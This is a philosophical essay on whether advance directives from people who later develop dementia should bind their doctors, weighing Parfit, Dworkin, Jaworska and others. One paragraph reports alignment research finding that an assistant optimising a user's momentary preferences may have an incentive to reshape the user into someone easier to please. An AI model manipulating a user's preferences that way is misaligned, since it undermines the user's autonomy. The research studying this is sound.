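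### The opposite verdict

Frankfurt's account can support the directive instead. Hirmiz (2026) uses it in *Dementia, advance directives, and second-order volitions* to argue that the earlier self's preferences should take precedence in most cases, particularly when the present self can no longer form second-order volitions and cannot meaningfully repudiate her earlier values.

In Frankfurt's terms, a patient who enjoys her song but cannot take a side for or against any of her desires is a wanton, so none of her present desires speaks for her. That alone does not show that her earlier refusal does. The wanton addict has no volition about his desires either, and nobody would settle his conflict by looking up what he wanted ten years ago unless they believed that a volition keeps its authority until the person repudiates it. Anyone who uses Frankfurt to defend advance directives needs a premise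 like this.

*New VSED Advance Directive* defends a similar premise for people who direct others to stop giving them food and drink by mouth once they have advanced dementia. (VSED stands for voluntarily stopping eating and drinking.) Suppose such a patient reaches for a glass of water. The article argues that she has not revoked her directive, because a person who revokes something must understand what she is revoking and that she is doing so. She has not changed her mind in the ordinary sense either, because reaching for the water shows only that she wants a drink, not that she has a new attitude or belief about surviving into advanced dementia.

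Hirmiz and Carter reach opposite verdicts partly because they require different things of the present patient. Hirmiz requires a second-order volition, an attitude that she must be able to form. Carter requires non-alienation, meaning that she would not repudiate her present life if she could reflect on it. Margo's cheerfulness is not a second-order volition, so it counts for nothing on Hirmiz's test. But it may be good evidence of non-alienation, and so nearly settle the matter on Carter's.

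People also disagree about the facts of what dementia does to someone's values. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* reports an argument that dementia removes a person's preferences, values and standards rather than changing them. If so, Margo has no new outlook that could conflict with the one she had when she signed. Agnieszka Jaworska and others believe that many patients with dementia can still value things. Even if Jaworska is wrong about Margo, Carter could argue that a settled disposition to go on living is enough. A defender of the earlier self would reply that a disposition isn't a judgement about whether to go on living, and the two sides would again disagree about which test to use.

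### A preference about the conflict itself

In *Precedent Autonomy and Subsequent Consent* (2004), the philosopher John K. Davis considers a person who has two conflicting preferences and a third about which of the two to satisfy. He calls the third a *resolution preference* and holds that respecting her autonomy means following it. A resolution preference resembles Frankfurt's second-order volition, except that she may hold the three preferences at different times.

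| | Declining capacity | Growing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier refusal | A woman refuses antibiotics in the event of dementia | A child of six refuses an operation |
| Later request | With dementia, she asks for them | As an adult, she wants to have had the operation |
| Resolution preference | Held earlier: follow the refusal, even if I ask for treatment | Held later: my parents should have overruled me |

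While she had capacity, the woman in the first column understood that she might one day ask for treatment, and she decided that her refusal should prevail. As a patient she can ask for antibiotics, but she can't compare the two wishes and choose between them. Her earlier decision is the only judgment she has made about the conflict, so Davis would follow it. This is *precedent autonomy*, the authority that a person's autonomous choice keeps after they lose autonomy.

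The child has no considered view about how to weigh her fear of the operation against what she will want as an adult, but she will have one when she grows up. Her parents can therefore appeal to *subsequent consent*, the approval she will later give to what they did against her wishes. They act before she has the resolution preference, while the woman's doctors act after she has lost hers. Davis does not think the timing matters. He thinks we can respect a wish long before or after the person has it, just as we can celebrate an event long after it happens.

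In ordinary life, a person's latest preference usually wins. *Precedent Autonomy, Surviving Interests, and Advance Medical Decisionmaking* (Davis, 2001) explains this by saying that we should respect her "most-inclusive" preference, the one she preferred to satisfy over its competitors. A woman who has decided to sell the house she once meant to keep normally remembers her old plan and prefers the new one, so her latest preference takes account of both. But when someone is losing capacity, an earlier preference may be the most inclusive one she ever has.

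Vogelstein offers a simpler explanation in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*. If he used to want chocolate ice cream and now wants strawberry, giving him strawberry respects his autonomy just because he wants it now, even if he has entirely forgotten about the chocolate and has no view about which wish should win. For people with full capacity, the two explanations nearly always lead to the same result. But if Vogelstein is right, the ordinary authority of a person's latest preference is no reason to follow their most inclusive preference when that is an earlier one.

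Subsequent consent also brings back the problem of manipulation. A couple might send their reluctant daughter to the sect leader's school, correctly predicting that she will be grateful when she leaves. The school will then have produced her resolution preference in their favour. To avoid approving of this, Davis would need a test of which resolution preferences are authentic, such as Christman's.

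### When there is no clear resolution

Some people have no resolution preference, and Margo may be one of them. When she signed her directive, she may have pictured herself as frightened and miserable. If she never considered that she might be happy, she took no view on whether her refusal should prevail over a happy patient's enjoyment of life. Her doctors could try to work out what she would have said, but Dworkin would count that reconstruction as their decision, not hers.

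Vogelstein describes a case with neither a resolution preference nor a present wish that conflicts with the former one. On Monday Jim orders a car in blue, a colour that has a deep, almost religious significance for him. On Tuesday an illness permanently destroys his colour vision and all his concepts and memories of colour. The dealer calls Jim's wife, Anne, to ask whether he still wants the special paint, which costs nothing extra. Jim no longer knows what blue is, and he has no wish to satisfy or frustrate his former desires. Vogelstein thinks Anne could choose another colour without failing to respect Jim's autonomy. If most people agree, a former wish needs further support before it can bind anyone, and a resolution preference might provide that support.

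Other people have two resolution preferences that conflict. A woman writes that if she ever asks for treatment, her doctors should ignore her. Two years later, when she has moderate dementia, her son reads the document to her, and she tells him to ignore it and listen to her. Each statement is about both wishes, so neither is obviously more inclusive. She could have a further preference about which statement to follow, but that would begin the regress that Watson saw in Frankfurt's account. Her doctors will probably ask whether she still has the capacity to revoke the directive, and follow the later statement if she does and the earlier one if she doesn't. The resolution preferences alone therefore don't settle the conflict.

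A resolution preference may also merely restate the first wish. In a thin sense, anyone who refuses antibiotics prefers that doctors follow the refusal and not some later request. If that were enough, the patient who asks for antibiotics would also have a resolution preference, in favour of her request, and every conflict would be between opposed resolution preferences. The idea is useful only if the person has considered the rival wish and decided between the two.

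Vogelstein tests this with a second version of Jim's story, in which Jim foresees his illness and says in advance that he wants a blue car even after he stops wanting one. Some people who thought that Anne could choose any colour may now feel that she should choose blue. Vogelstein distrusts that reaction. Only the content of Jim's wish has changed, and Vogelstein finds it implausible that this could determine whether a former wish bears on someone's autonomy. He suspects that people are biased because they want their own directives to be followed.

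The content of a wish has some effect on how long it is meant to last. Someone who orders lunch for tomorrow normally wants it only if he will still be hungry, but an alcoholic who gives away his key wants his partner to keep it precisely when he no longer agrees. Anne learns from Jim's announcement that his wish was of the second kind, which she could not have known from the order alone. But she still needs a reason to act on it, because Jim will never care about blue again, whereas the alcoholic will probably be glad the next morning that his partner refused.

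## Do wishes that a person no longer has still count?

A man who badly wanted a motorcycle at twenty and has no interest in one at fifty would be puzzled to hear that he still has a reason to buy one. Healthy people lose wishes all the time, and they mostly act on what they want now and what they expect to want later. If they are right to do so, Margo's doctors need a special reason to act on a wish she no longer has.

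### How desires end

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked whether it is irrational to give no weight to one's past desires. He was criticising a theory of self-interest on which each of us has most reason to do what will best fulfil all our desires over our whole lives. Those include the desires we used to have, so anyone who accepts the theory seems to have to count them.

We can easily ignore some past desires because they depended on the person continuing to have them. In the afternoon, a man may want to go swimming when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to by then. If he would then rather stay by the fire, he loses nothing by missing the swim. Many wishes for pleasures are like this, because getting what we used to want seldom pleases us once we have stopped wanting it. A past wish for a motorcycle is presumably another example.

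We want some things to happen even if we later stop wanting them. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows that they will never meet again and that he will soon stop thinking about her, but he wants her to succeed regardless.

In his main example, a man's two strongest desires for fifty years are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours, and he makes regular payments to a preservation fund. If asked, he would have said that he wanted both things even if he later stopped caring about them. Even a theory that counts only desires about a person's own life must count his wish to be a saviour. Then he develops a new passion and loses interest in the city, with only a few years left to live. If his desires count equally whenever he has them, and strong desires count for more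 the longer they last, nothing he wants in those few years may outweigh the desires he held for fifty. In that case, the theory implies that it would be irrational for him to stop paying, although he will never again want to pay.

A defender of the theory might reply that the person has changed his mind. If he decided that Venice was not worth saving, his old desire depended on a judgement he now rejects, and it seems reasonable for him to ignore it. Parfit accepted this unless the person regards the change as a corruption. People lose their ideals, and their judgement can decline. Many poets, Parfit remarked, make worse selections in each new edition of their selected poems. But someone who thinks his ideals have decayed still believes what he used to believe and cares about it less.

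This reply creates another problem for the theory, because if a man can ignore values he has given up, it is unclear why he must respect values he has not yet acquired. Thomas Nagel described a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and who expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If he gave his future values equal weight, he would have to avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. But he thinks those future values are worthless, so he can hardly give them the same weight as values he believes in. Parfit concluded that where our reasons depend on values, we must give priority to the values we accept when we act.

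Parfit took seriously the worry that it is arrogant to trust one's present values over those one held at twenty or will hold at seventy, but he pointed out that the same worry applies to other people's values. Someone who doubts that he is especially likely to be right now should also doubt that he is more likely to be right than other sensible people. He would then have to give their values equal weight too, and his own earlier values would get no special treatment for being his. If the wishes in Margo's directive deserve weight only because she was a good judge when she signed it, the views of an equally good judge who had never met her would deserve the same weight.

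Many desires also fade without any change of mind. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. By the time he wrote *Reasons and Persons*, he had no wish to write poems, though he thought poetry just as worthwhile as before. If past desires of this kind count, he still had a strong reason to write poems, which he said most of us would find hard to believe. If they don't count because they are past, then it matters when a person has a desire, and the young can't be told to save for old age on the ground that timing is irrelevant.

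### What kind of desire is a directive?

People write advance directives for a time when they may have forgotten what they wanted, so a directive is not usually conditional on the wish persisting, though it may have other conditions. If Margo refused antibiotics only because she expected to be miserable, she may have wanted doctors to follow the refusal only if she was miserable. But a woman who objected to spending the end of her life with dementia, however pleasant it turned out to be, had an unconditional desire.

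She did not lose that desire by changing her mind, since she can probably no longer consider the question. People who die also lose their desires without rejecting them. Her directive, like the wish to be a poet, therefore expresses an unconditional desire that ended without a change of mind. This seems to weaken the case for following the directive, because few people think that the middle-aged Parfit had to write poems.

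An important difference, though, is that he could still consider his old ambition and decide against it, which may be part of why sending him back to his desk seems absurd. Suppose instead that an accident at twenty-four had destroyed the young man's interest in words and left him with a love of music. His friends would surely take him to concerts and not make him write. But if they found a drawer of finished poems, many of them would see some point in publishing them, because he had wanted it so much. Vogelstein's example of Jim, whose wife may order a car in any colour once he has forgotten what blue is, suggests the opposite. Even people who would publish the poems need not think the old desire could outweigh something the young man now enjoys.

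### Adding up desires that change

The philosopher Richard Brandt made a more basic objection in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), that once a person's desires change, it is no longer clear what it would mean to satisfy them as much as possible. For example, a sceptic who rebelled against a religious upbringing has wanted for most of his life that nobody call a priest when he is dying, but on his deathbed he weakens and asks for one. It is unclear whether calling the priest would satisfy his desires as much as possible.

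Suppose a man has objected for forty years to having a priest at his deathbed, with a strength of 1, but on his last day he wants one with a strength of 1,000. If we multiply the strength of each desire by the number of days he has it, the objection wins by about 14,600 to 1,000, yet hardly anyone would send the priest away for that reason. If we count only what he wants at the end, we ignore his convictions as an adult. The principle that we should maximise satisfaction doesn't specify which method to use. Brandt preferred to measure welfare by happiness, which at least occurs at definite times.

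Judging a whole life raises the same difficulty. Bricker's *Prudence* considers a man who achieves every goal he set when he was young, then looks back in old age with disgust and regret at pursuits he now considers vain. He has done very well by the standards of his youth but wasted his best years by those of his old age. To say whether he lived prudently, we would need to know his conception of the good, but that conception changed between youth and old age.

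Sometimes a choice changes the preferences we would use to judge it. A man deciding whether to marry may know that he will prefer whichever life he didn't choose. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* points out that this is a problem even for people who don't think that desires alone determine what is good for us. They may hold that marriage and single life are equally worthwhile and use a person's preference only to break the tie. But this man's preference will depend on which life he has, so it can't break the tie.

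R. M. Hare's response, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), was to restrict which preferences enter the total. He sorted them by when a person has the preference and which time it is about. The woman who set her alarm for an early train has all the kinds he distinguished:

- A *now-for-now* preference is a present preference about the present. At ten in the evening she wants a cup of tea.
- A *now-for-then* preference is a present preference about another time. At ten in the evening she wants to get up at five.
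- A *then-for-then* preference is one she will have at another time, about that time. At five she will want to stay in bed, and at ten the next morning she will want to be at her meeting.

Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, quotes Hare's rule of prudence, which requires us always to have an overriding preference now for maximising the satisfaction of our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. These are the preferences we have at any time about that same time. The woman's evening wish to get up is about the next morning, so it has no weight of its own. She should probably still get up, because at ten she will care about the meeting more than she cares at five about another hour's sleep. Hare can thus explain why the evening wish seemed to have authority over the morning one without giving it any weight for being earlier or calmer.

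Margo's directive was a now-for-then preference, and no later preference supports it the way the wish to be at the meeting supports getting up early. She will never be glad that her doctors withheld the antibiotics. If she would go on wanting and getting things like her song, Hare's rule favours treating her.

Hajdin notes that the rule can easily look ad hoc. People do have strong now-for-then preferences, and a theory that measures welfare by preferences needs a reason to exclude them. They resemble the external preferences that Dworkin wanted to exclude, but they are about oneself at another time rather than about other people. Hajdin discusses an account that treats both as ill-formed. He suggests that its supporters could make it easier to accept by arguing that genuine examples are very rare, and that most apparent ones are ordinary preferences that people have described badly. For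 instance, someone who seems to have an external preference against homosexuality may really want to live in a certain kind of society, which he vaguely thinks homosexuality threatens.

The same reinterpretation would not fit most directives, because people who sign one usually want the doctor to follow it when the time comes. They would not be satisfied with a doctor who reassured them and secretly planned to ignore it. The reinterpretation would fit Margo if she signed only to stop worrying about her future, since signing would then have given her what she wanted, whatever her doctors did years later.

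### When does a satisfied desire benefit someone?

Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2005) also avoids Brandt's problem, by defending the view that getting what you want benefits you only if you want it when you get it. We can then ask how far a person has, at each moment, what she wants at that moment, and add the results over her life. Buying the motorcycle would not benefit the man of fifty. Calling the priest would benefit the dying sceptic, and having no priest around benefited him earlier if he cared about that then.

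This view excludes more than the conditional desires that Parfit set aside. The speaker in the conference talk *Past Desires and Well-being* (Oxford Podcasts, 2013) agreed that some desires are not conditional on the person continuing to have them, but still defended the claim that people gain nothing when a past desire about the present comes true. If that claim is correct, following Margo's refusal can't benefit her now merely because she once wanted it followed.

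I think the best counterexample would be a case where someone removes a desire in order to frustrate it.

 

A swindler wants the house that a woman has spent thirty years restoring. He slips her a drug that permanently ends her interest in the house, then takes the house. On Heathwood's view, losing the house doesn't harm her once she no longer wants it. Heathwood can reply that the drug harmed her by taking away years of satisfied desire. But suppose the drug also gives her an equally strong passion for collecting stamps, which she can easily satisfy. Her life now contains as much satisfied desire as it would have without the drug, yet most people would still think the swindler had deprived her of something important. Dementia has also ended Margo's earlier interests and left her with simpler wishes that are easy to satisfy, though nobody is to blame.

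Counting past desires also has awkward results. Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Few people would say that the man has any reason to take the ride if he dreads it by then. A defender of past desires can reply that a six-year-old doesn't know what he will enjoy at fifty. The wish to be a poet is a harder case, because it lasted seventeen years and continued well into adulthood.

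In Dale Dorsey's version, fulfilling a desire is good for a person at the time when he has the desire, so the view doesn't imply that the former poet would gain anything now. If Venice survives, its survival was good for its supporter during the fifty years he wanted it, even if he stopped caring before anyone knew the outcome.

This has an odd consequence for people who get what they wanted long after they stopped wanting it. Suppose a girl has a wretched year at fourteen, when she longs to live by the sea. At sixty, when she no longer cares where she lives, she moves to the coast because of her husband's job. On Dorsey's view, the move makes it true that the year she was fourteen was better for her than it would otherwise have been. Dorsey need not claim that the move changes the past, since a later event can also make a prediction from that year correct without changing the past. But it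 is hard to believe that at fifty-nine she could not yet know how well that year had gone for her.

Even if moving did benefit her younger self, that might not give her a reason to move. *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences* (Bykvist 2003) addresses the further question of whether past preferences should influence what we do. Someone who accepts Dorsey's view could think that withholding antibiotics from Margo would make her earlier years go better, while giving them to her would improve her coming years. Her doctors would then have to decide how much each benefit matters.

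### Giving weights to earlier and later selves

Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to do this in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves, meaning the person at each of those times, somewhat like members of a group that has to make a decision together. A Cardiff University blog post, also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, applies the idea to someone who is deciding whether to become a parent and knows that parenthood may change her values. On this approach, she should give a weight to the value each of her selves would place on becoming a parent and combine them, rather than judge only by the values she has now.

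Suppose we could measure how good each outcome is by the values of Margo's earlier self and of her present self:

| | Earlier self | Present self |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 2 | 7 |
| Refusal | 8 | 3 |

Let *w* be the weight of the earlier self and 1 − *w* the weight of the present self. Treatment scores 2*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 5*w*. Refusal scores 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 5*w*. Treatment scores higher only if *w* is below 0.4. With equal weights, refusal scores 5.5 and treatment scores 4.5, because the earlier self has more at stake. The outcomes differ by 6 on her scale and by 4 on the present self's.

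The answer therefore depends on what determines the weights. According to the post, a person's decisions affect her future selves, so she is obliged to take their values into account, though she may be allowed to give her present values somewhat more weight. The result then depends on when the decision is made. When Margo signed, she was the one deciding, and she might have given her own values a weight of 0.6, which favours refusal. If her present self gets the extra weight now that she is ill, the earlier self's weight might fall to 0.35, which favours treatment. But her doctors are the ones deciding now, so it is unclear whether anyone should get the extra weight.

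The post suggests that past selves may also have a claim if their sacrifices put the person where she is today. Perhaps Margo went without holidays for years to pay for the care that now keeps her comfortable. It seems fair to spend the money roughly as she intended. But parents also make great sacrifices for their children, and this does not entitle them to decide whether a grown child should have antibiotics. If a sacrifice gives Margo's earlier self more say than a parent has, the reason must be that the later life is her own, so the sacrifice alone does not explain her authority.

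Comparing the two selves' numbers also requires that both use the same unit. Economists can construct a scale for one person from her choices between gambles, but its unit is arbitrary. If we double the earlier self's numbers to 4 and 16, they still describe her preferences correctly, but treatment now wins only if her weight is below 0.25. If we instead set each self's worse outcome at 0 and her better one at 1, treatment wins if the earlier self's weight is below 0.5, but this removes any difference in how much the two selves have at stake.

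A better approach might be to use something that matters equally to both selves as the unit, such as avoiding an hour of toothache. But it is hard to know whether it is equally bad for both. Margo might find the pain more frightening now because she doesn't understand why she has it, or less bad because she doesn't dread its return. Her doctors also can't ask her how many hours of toothache she would accept for another year of painting. They would have to estimate her numbers from her behaviour, and someone else's estimate could easily put the threshold on the other side of the chosen weight.

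Researchers who design AI assistants face a similar choice when users change their minds. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. They compared eight rules for deciding which of a user's preferences an assistant should try to satisfy. An assistant that goes by what she wants at each moment may have an incentive to change her into someone easier to please, while one that goes by her initial preferences may hold her to wishes she has good reason to give up. The most cautious rule allows only actions that she would rate at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences she might come to have, which often leaves only doing nothing. Each of the eight rules either risked influence that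 users might not want or was too cautious to be much use. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, add that an apparent change of preference may not be a change of mind. They asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. Some participants came to rely on fewer considerations as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had worked out what they thought or that they were getting tired, and the researchers could not tell which from the choices alone.

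## Does respect for autonomy favour the earlier choice or the present one?

Many defenders of advance directives think Margo's earlier refusal is binding, rather than one consideration to weigh against others. They think that she was entitled to decide about her own treatment, and that doctors who respect her autonomy must follow her decision even if treating her would do more good. But people with dementia still make choices, and respect for autonomy might require doctors to follow those instead.

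Margo may have no view about antibiotics, so she is not the best patient for testing this. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case. Before her illness, a woman valued independence above everything and firmly opposed prolonging her life if she developed Alzheimer's disease. By the middle stages of the disease, she no longer cares about independence but is still devoted to her family. Her short-term memory is so poor that she is constantly confused and can't work out how to act on that devotion. Suppose this woman, here called Ruth, has pneumonia and tells the doctor she wants to get better so that she can be with her daughter. A few minutes later she has forgotten that she is ill.

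### Dworkin's argument for the directive

Dworkin's case for following a directive like Ruth's has four steps:

1. We let capable people make choices that they know are bad for them, so the point of autonomy can't simply be to promote their welfare.
2. Its point is to let people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions.
3. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do this, so she has no right of autonomy that others follow her present choices.
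4. She could do it when she signed her directive, and deciding how her life should end was part of shaping it. Her right to autonomy therefore requires others to follow the directive, unless she changed her mind while she still had the ability.

We let people smoke even when they admit that smoking is bad for them. The evidentiary view, on which we defer to people as the best judges of their own interests, can't explain this, so Dworkin replaces it with what he calls the integrity view. On this view, the right to decide makes each person responsible for her own life, so that we can "lead our own lives rather than being led along them". A patient who chooses death over the amputation of his legs may be choosing badly, but others respect the choice because it belongs to a life built on his values.

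Most people's lives are less coherent than this suggests. Dworkin mentions people who are fanatical about their health and still smoke. He answers that the right to decide protects the ability to live coherently, even in people who use that ability badly or hardly at all. Someone who drifts from one whim to the next keeps the right because he could live differently.

This ability is more general than decision-making capacity, which concerns one decision at a time. A man who can't follow the details of a complicated operation may still see how his choices fit into a life organised around his convictions. Dworkin thinks a patient with mild dementia still has the ability if her choices are fairly stable, fit the general character of her earlier life, and contradict each other no more than other people's do. She has lost it if her choices systematically conflict or reflect no coherent character.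 If she is lucid at intervals but wants something quite different each time, Dworkin says she lacks the ability even when she is lucid, because it is the ability to give structure to a continuing life.

He suggests more tentatively that a patient may also have lost the ability if her choices break radically with her former values. Defenders of directives should be wary of this test, since it would disqualify the patients who come to disagree with their directives. It also seems wrong about healthy people. If a banker breaks with his former values and becomes a monk at fifty, we don't conclude that he can't run his own life.

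A patient who has lost the ability to make autonomous choices still has a right to have others act in her best interests. Her wishes may help show what those interests are, but she has no right to make decisions that go against them.

### The Jehovah's Witness who begs for blood

One objection to Dworkin's last step is that autonomy protects only a person's present decisions. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness signs a document telling doctors not to give him a blood transfusion even if he weakens and asks for one. After an accident, he is bleeding to death and begs for blood. Dworkin agrees that doctors should give it to him, which seems to show that the latest wish takes priority.

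There are two explanations of why the man's plea for blood overrides the document he signed refusing it. Perhaps the document was only ever evidence of what he would want, and his plea shows that the evidence is out of date. Or perhaps his plea is a new exercise of the same right he exercised when he signed. The explanations lead to different conclusions if the accident has deranged him. If the document was only evidence, doctors may give him the blood, because he certainly wants it. But if only an exercise of his right can cancel the document, it remains in force, because a deranged plea doesn't count as one.

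Dworkin asks us to suppose that the man will recover his senses and be appalled to learn that he received blood. In that case, Dworkin thinks, the transfusion would violate his autonomy. The man is demanding the transfusion, so we can't say that he still objects to it, as we might of a patient who is asleep. A past decision can therefore require doctors to override a present wish. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

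Dworkin argues that the man's ability to revoke his decision matters, rather than his future regret. In another variation, the man is clear-headed and pleads for the blood because he finds that he wants to live, although everyone is sure that he will be appalled tomorrow. Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him. If the man has lost the ability to revoke his decision, his later regret merely confirms that he had not changed his mind while he still could.

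This reply shows that regret is not enough to defeat a plea, but not that a lack of ability is enough without regret. The deranged man lacks the ability and will regret the transfusion, whereas Ruth lacks the ability but will never regret the antibiotics. A closer parallel to Ruth would be a Witness whose injury permanently destroys his reason and his faith, and who would live contentedly for years if he had the blood. To be consistent, Dworkin must say that doctors should let this man die. Anyone who would save him has a reason to doubt that precedent autonomy extends to dementia, even if they agree with Dworkin about the man who recovers.

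Dworkin accepted that respecting a patient's autonomy can require doctors to deny him treatment he pleads for, because of a document he signed years earlier. He allowed that we might be unable to refuse the patient, or might think it inhumane, but he insisted that treating him would then violate his autonomy for the sake of something else.

### Choosing and being predictable

Dworkin gives authority only to decisions a patient actually made, and only if she considered the circumstances she is now in when she made them. He mentions the 1980 Massachusetts case *In re Spring*, in which a family persuaded a judge to end a man's treatment by arguing that he had been vigorous and loved physical activity. His past way of life may have been good evidence about his interests, but it was not a decision about treatment.

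The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock explain the difference by calling a directive "performative". The term comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes remarks such as "I accept your offer" that perform an act rather than merely report one. An estate agent who knows his client well may be certain that she would accept an offer for her house, but she hasn't sold it until she accepts. Buchanan and Brock similarly regard a capable patient's choice as an act of will, which has a moral weight that even good evidence of her preferences lacks.

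Software that predicts patients' preferences makes the distinction matter in practice. Funer and Hempeler review the proposals in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026). In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested surveying large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and using the results to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want, given characteristics such as age, education and religion. More recently, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own emails, blog posts and medical records, so that doctors could ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would choose. Doctors can ask relatives instead, but relatives were wrong about a third of the time in studies that asked them to guess a family member's choices in hypothetical cases.

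Funer and Hempeler accept that these tools could help when a patient has left no guidance, but they rank any prediction below a directive, partly because a directive is direct evidence of what the patient thought, while a prediction is inferred from correlations. This reason won't always favour the directive, since, as they acknowledge, directives are often vague or don't fit the situation. A model trained on last year's emails might be a better guide to what a patient would choose than a form she signed twenty years ago.

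Their other reason, which they take from Buchanan and Brock, would hold even if the predictions were perfect. Suppose Ruth had never signed anything, but a program could establish with certainty that she would have refused the antibiotics. Knowing this might give her doctors a good reason not to treat her, but they would not be following a choice of hers, because she never made one.

A patient can turn a prediction into a choice by adopting it. Funer and Hempeler describe a tool that tells a patient what percentage of people like him would want resuscitation if their chance of surviving to leave hospital were above 30 per cent. He can then consider whether he agrees. A patient might also instruct her doctors to follow a program's predictions once she loses capacity, much as she might appoint her sister to decide. The program's output would then have authority because she authorised it, regardless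 of its accuracy. However, Funer and Hempeler warn that such tools can nudge people towards particular answers, in which case accepting a prediction may not be much of a choice.

This supports Dworkin's claim that a directive has a standing that a guess lacks, but it does not show how long a directive binds or what it takes to cancel one. People's instructions about their own affairs ordinarily hold only until they change them. For example, someone who told her hairdresser last week to cut her hair short can say today that she wants it long. Whether Ruth's plea cancels her directive depends on which abilities a person needs for her present choices to have authority.

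### The capacity to value

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's argument but disputes what he says dementia takes away. Dworkin later defined the capacity for autonomy as the ability to act out of genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self. Jaworska points out that this definition combines the ability to have convictions, which she calls the capacity to value, with the ability to carry them out in a complicated world. Ruth has the capacity to value but lacks the ability to carry out her convictions.

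Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, retells Jaworska's example of a patient who didn't know what day it was, remembered nothing new and got lost looking for the bathroom. She still wanted to volunteer as a research subject, because she believed she should "help her fellow man". She wanted to do this because she thought helping people was right, not just for a pleasant experience, and she could still apply that belief to a choice in front of her.

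In Jaworska's view, if someone can still value in this way, her present interests have authority, and whoever decides for her should help her act on her values. Jaworska disagrees most directly with Dworkin in holding that such a person doesn't need a conception of her life as a whole. Ruth can't say how her devotion to her daughter fits with the independence she once prized, but she can still care about her daughter and think it right to do so. Her doctor can work out that antibiotics are the way to keep them together.

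I think Dworkin's best reply uses his own objection to reconstructing a patient's wishes. He held that autonomy lets people construct their own lives and does not license others to construct whatever lives seem most fitting for them. If Ruth supplies a value and someone else decides what follows from it, that person is largely running her life. Jaworska can answer that capable people depend on others too. A client who wants to provide for his children may not know how to set up a trust, but the trust his lawyer draws up still expresses his wishes.

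The comparison with the lawyer works when the patient's values clearly favour one option. Ruth wants to be with her daughter, and she can't be if she dies of pneumonia. But suppose she also still believes that parents should never be a burden on their children. Her devotion to her family is then a reason both for and against treatment. The client could tell his lawyer which of two conflicting aims matters more to him, but Ruth can't, so someone else must rank her values. Dworkin could fairly say that ranking one's own values is the part of running a life that autonomy protects.

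It is also unclear how many patients can value things. Sergeant cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves believing it valuable, treating it as a reason to act, and feeling emotions about it that one believes appropriate. Ruth probably meets these conditions. Sergeant thinks even Margo may, because she seeks out the things she enjoys day after day. But a person can seek out chocolate every day without believing it is worth caring about, and nothing in Firlik's description of Margo suggests that she believes this about her song.

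### Any exercise of will

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin sets the requirement lower still. According to the Stanford entry, her 2004 response to Dworkin treats control over one's own experience as a key part of what autonomy protects. A person who can make choices and exhibit a will can exercise this control, even if her choices express no values. Ruth's plea would therefore count even if she could give no reason for it. *Advance decisions in dementia* makes a related case for a right to make present choices, based on the "sense of liberty" this gives patients.

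This is plausible for much of daily life. If a nursing home resident wants to wear the green jumper and a carer puts her in the blue one because it was on top of the pile, the carer has done her a small wrong, even if the blue one is just as warm and she has no convictions about what she wears.

A defender of Dworkin's threshold can agree and still deny that her will has the authority to cancel a directive. The Stanford entry gives the general form of this reply, which is that a capacity to express values has an importance "of an altogether different order". For example, parents should often let a three-year-old choose his cup, because it matters to him that he chooses, but they don't let him refuse a vaccination. In Groll's terms, parents should weigh the child's will, but it doesn't settle the matter.

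Shiffrin's supporters can reply to this comparison that parents overrule the child for his own good, since the vaccine will benefit him. If doctors withhold antibiotics from a patient who pleads for them, she will die, and their only justification is that they are respecting what she used to want. Overruling someone's will needs a stronger justification when it goes against her present good than when it serves it. Dworkin would say that he has one, because he thinks the patient's deepest interests are still those she formed when she was capable. But this is a claim about her good, and if we reject it, the example of the child gives Dworkin much less support.

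A low threshold doesn't always favour treatment. In an example from the Stanford entry, a patient writes "I am a fighter" in her directive and asks doctors never to stop life-sustaining treatment. If she later becomes severely demented and pulls out her drip because it annoys her, she is also exercising her will. Shiffrin's supporters would have a reason to leave the drip out, while Dworkin would have a reason to put it back.

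### Drawing a line through a gradual decline

Each of these accounts needs a point at which a patient's present choices lose their authority, but abilities fade slowly in dementia and depend on circumstances. Soofi (2022), in *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*, describes research on planning, which people presumably need to direct their own lives. On the Tower of London test, a planning puzzle, people with mild to moderate dementia solved the simplest problems as often as a comparison group but did worse on the harder ones. In another study, none of the participants with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease reached the end of a complicated route, but they could still plan parts of it in familiar situations where the information they needed was easy to find. Ruth might similarly seem in charge of her life in her own kitchen but lost in a hospital.

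An ability that seemed lost occasionally returns. In *That was just your life*, Vulliermet and Kenis (2024) describe a Mrs G., who was mute and did not interact with her husband until she took a drug for dementia and improved dramatically. They also report the philosopher Emily Walsh's observation that Dworkin's argument is persuasive only if we share his belief that people in the later stages of dementia cannot lead a life in character. Dworkin's threshold may still be the right one, but a doctor who applies it needs evidence of what the particular patient can do, beyond a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.

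### Losing values and choosing new ones

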